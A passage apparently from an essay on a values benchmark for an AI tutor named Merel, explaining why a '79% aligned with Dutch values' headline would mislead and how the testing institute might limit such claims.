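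| Answerable | The institute's director of testing, who signs this statement |

The comparison figures are probably the most useful line for a reader new to the benchmark. They show that Merel does much better than random choice but resembles Dutch adults less than Germans do. The conversations with pupils matter more to a school than the score does, because they are the only evidence on the page about how Merel might behave as a tutor. The appeal panel lets people object early, without organising the kind of boycott law schools needed to get U.S. News to change its formula.

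A press officer could turn the same result into "Merel certified 79% aligned with Dutch values". The arithmetic is correct (1 − 0.21 = 0.79), and the result is the average overlap between the two sets of answers. But by the same calculation, German adults are 84% aligned with Dutch values, and a model that answers at random is 62% aligned. For Muslims the figure is 63%. The headline also replaces "answers" with "values", and "certified" suggests that someone has approved Merel for use in schools, although teachers rejected almost one conversation in six.

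Percentages also make it easy to draw comparisons that the scale may not support. Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that the conclusions anyone can draw about an AI system depend on how they measured it, and that AI researchers seldom check which conclusions their scales allow. Nobody has shown that a tutor whose score rises from 79% to 89% improves as much as one whose score rises from 69% to 79%, or improves at all.

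The institute could allow the developer to advertise the score only alongside the figures for German adults and random choice, and withdraw permission to use its name if the developer leaves them out. It can't stop newspapers from shortening its findings.
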